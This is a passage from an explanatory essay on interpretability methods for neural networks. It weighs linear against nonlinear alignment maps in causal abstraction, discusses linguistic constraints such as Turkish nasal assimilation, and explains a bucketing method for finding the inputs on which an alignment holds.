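A researcher can also search linear maps first without believing that networks are linear, because the results tend to be useful. Neuroscientists defend their use of linear maps in a similar way, arguing that if we can decode some information linearly, a downstream system can probably read it easily too. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this defence plausible as a heuristic. For language models, the best evidence that linear maps are useful is the predictions that Huang and colleagues made with them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued for a related standard, that we may call something a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. Under that standard, we would judge a map by its predictions, whether or not it is linear.

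The rule "start with linear maps" fails wherever another class of maps predicts and controls better for similar effort. In the GRU experiments, it was poor advice for the small networks but fine for the large ones.

Being able to control a network doesn't by itself justify the rule. The swap that tied a review's topic to its sentiment in Llama worked on new reviews, but someone who concluded that Llama infers sentiment from whether a review is about food or entertainment would probably make bad predictions about the unmodified model. To test the rule, researchers also have to check predictions about what the network does when nobody intervenes.

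Sutter and colleagues' advice to decide case by case fits this reading best, because it lets the answer differ between features. The advice doesn't specify what counts as a good reason to expect linearity. Evidence about the same variable from another method or a closely related model seems reasonable, but the linear search itself can't justify that expectation.

### What a failed search leaves open

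After a successful search, the experimenter can remove the subspace, plot it, or try it on new words, and has a fair chance of finding out if it is spurious. A failed search produces only a low IIA, which can be the same for several different causes. The variable may be absent, in another layer, or stored nonlinearly. It may overlap with another variable at an angle that a rotation can't handle, or gradient descent may have missed a subspace that exists.

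Even "absent" is hard to define without restricting the maps, because an unrestricted search could find $Y_1$ in the input layer, before the network has compared anything. A missing variable differs from a nonlinearly coded one in how much computation the map has to add, and a low linear IIA doesn't measure that.

Nonlinear maps can also fail for unclear reasons, as they did with the algorithm that copies the first object. In the two smallest Pythia models, they aligned the indirect-object algorithm perfectly before training but less well after. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, which would concentrate their hidden states along a few directions and make the relevant information harder for a map to extract. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of a four-layer map dipped around training step 1,000, perhaps because the model was then mostly predicting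 common words and ignoring the context. These explanations are guesses, but they show that a drop in IIA needn't mean the network has lost a variable.

When no subspace works in a transformer, swapping the whole hidden state at one token can help explain why. The swap copies everything that state encodes, linearly or not, and doesn't replace the states at other tokens. If the model's answer doesn't change to match the source input, a nonlinear code at that token isn't a good explanation for the failure. If the answer does change to match, the state carries the variable or something computed from it, and other kinds of map are worth trying.

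### Comparing classes of map on one network

Sutter and colleagues propose running several classes of map on the same network, since each class assumes a different encoding. Some patterns of results are much more informative than others.

- **Rotations and small nonlinear maps both succeed.** The variable is linear as far as anyone can tell, and the nonlinear map adds nothing.
- **Rotations fail, and a small nonlinear map succeeds on new inputs but not on an untrained copy.** This is the best evidence for a nonlinear code that swaps alone can give.
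- **Only large nonlinear maps succeed, and they also succeed on an untrained copy.** The map is probably doing the computation.
- **Everything fails.** The variable may be absent, or the maps may be too weak or badly trained.

Real results are rarely this clean. *Parasite Features* notes that the gap it found between rotations and slightly richer linear maps doesn't by itself indicate a spurious alignment, because networks may well use representations that rotations can't find. Only further tests, such as removing the plane, cast doubt on the carry.

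### Constraints from linguistics

Researchers can also use what they know about the task to restrict alignments. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris (2025) argue that the space of possible alignment maps is almost unconstrained, which makes results hard to reproduce and often unfalsifiable. They make four proposals in response.

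1. Restrict alignment maps to subspaces that are consistent with the rules linguists have described.
2. Treat each linguistic generalisation as a hypothesis about the model's internal causal structure.
3. Test causal claims for necessity and sufficiency, and by intervention.
4. Measure how localised a representation is.

One of their examples is from Turkish. The *n* in *sen* stays the same before *-de*, giving *sende*, but before *-ge* it becomes *ŋ*, the sound at the end of the English word "sing", giving *seŋge*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should produce *senge*, and switching it on in the wrong place should produce *seŋde*. We would not expect either mistake from a model that had only memorised the correct forms. In another example, *kitap* becomes *kitapta* whether the suffix starts as *-da* or *-ta*. The predicted output is the same with the feature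 on or off, so the researcher has to check for a change in an internal variable instead.

This approach helps because linguists worked out the rules without looking at the network, and because the rules interact, which gives a false alignment more opportunities to fail. However, a phonological rule predicts which forms should appear, not the geometry of the hidden state. The first proposal still refers to subspaces, so it narrows the choice among linear maps without explaining why the maps should be linear. A respectable theory of the task doesn't rule out spurious alignments either, since the carry comes from ordinary school arithmetic and a spurious alignment was still mistaken for it. The position paper argues for a research programme, and whether the constraints improve alignments in practice is still to be tested.

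Linguistic theory can also predict where an alignment should transfer. "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" look different, but in both the object of "ate" comes earlier than usual. An important hypothesis in linguistics is that such constructions share an underlying structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses causal interventions to study this in language models. If a model treats the two constructions alike, a map trained on one should work on the other, while a map that had memorised one pattern of words probably wouldn't. This test works for both linear and nonlinear maps.

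### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

In a logic experiment with GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues showed how a partial variable can score 0.78. They use a four-step method to identify which inputs an alignment works for.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the interpretation.
2. Find a candidate alignment, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors.
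3. Connect pairs of inputs that pass the swap test in both directions, then search for large, densely connected groups, or buckets.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In the logic task, the model computes $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$. The first pass sorted the inputs by whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true, which suggested treating $o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a separate variable. DAS then aligned this variable almost perfectly at one position in layer 7, and less well at an earlier position in layer 5. Bucketing the earlier alignment separated out the inputs where $o_1$ was false. Two passes recovered the whole algorithm, starting from only its output. Li and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the formula $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which gives the same output for every input.

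They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts that list ten groups of entities, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled a cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer through the group's position in the list. Swapping the whole vector at layer 15 worked well for groups near the ends of the list and badly for those in the middle, and only 24% of pairs were connected. The main bucket contained mostly groups 0, 1, 2 and 9, counting from zero. A classifier that used only the position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. Since the swap copied the entire state, a linear restriction on the map can't explain the failure in the middle of the list, so the hypothesis itself must be incomplete there.

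The third experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on facts about cities from RAVEL. To isolate a city's language, it used a version of DAS that learns to change one attribute while preserving the others, but IIA was only 14.3% on held-out data. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder where almost no interventions worked. Li and colleagues infer that the method kept the attributes apart only by collapsing the representation of language.

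But the 98% isn't evidence that the subspace holds the language. When both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay English, so a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. High IIA within a bucket is informative only if the variable takes different values there, as $o_5$ does in the logic task when $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false.

Bucketing can make a failed linear search more useful, but it doesn't reveal whether the code is nonlinear. If one coordinate stores two bits as $x = 2A + B$, a linear swap that copies $x$ to transfer $A$ works whenever the base and the source have the same $B$. The graph therefore splits into two perfect buckets, $x = 0, 2$ and $x = 1, 3$. An algorithm that left out $B$ could produce the same buckets. The researcher can still see from them that $B$ is involved, and a small nonlinear map that separates $A$ from $B$ would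 be sensible to try next.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from, and that they mostly tested simple hypotheses with one variable. With several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large bucket is left.
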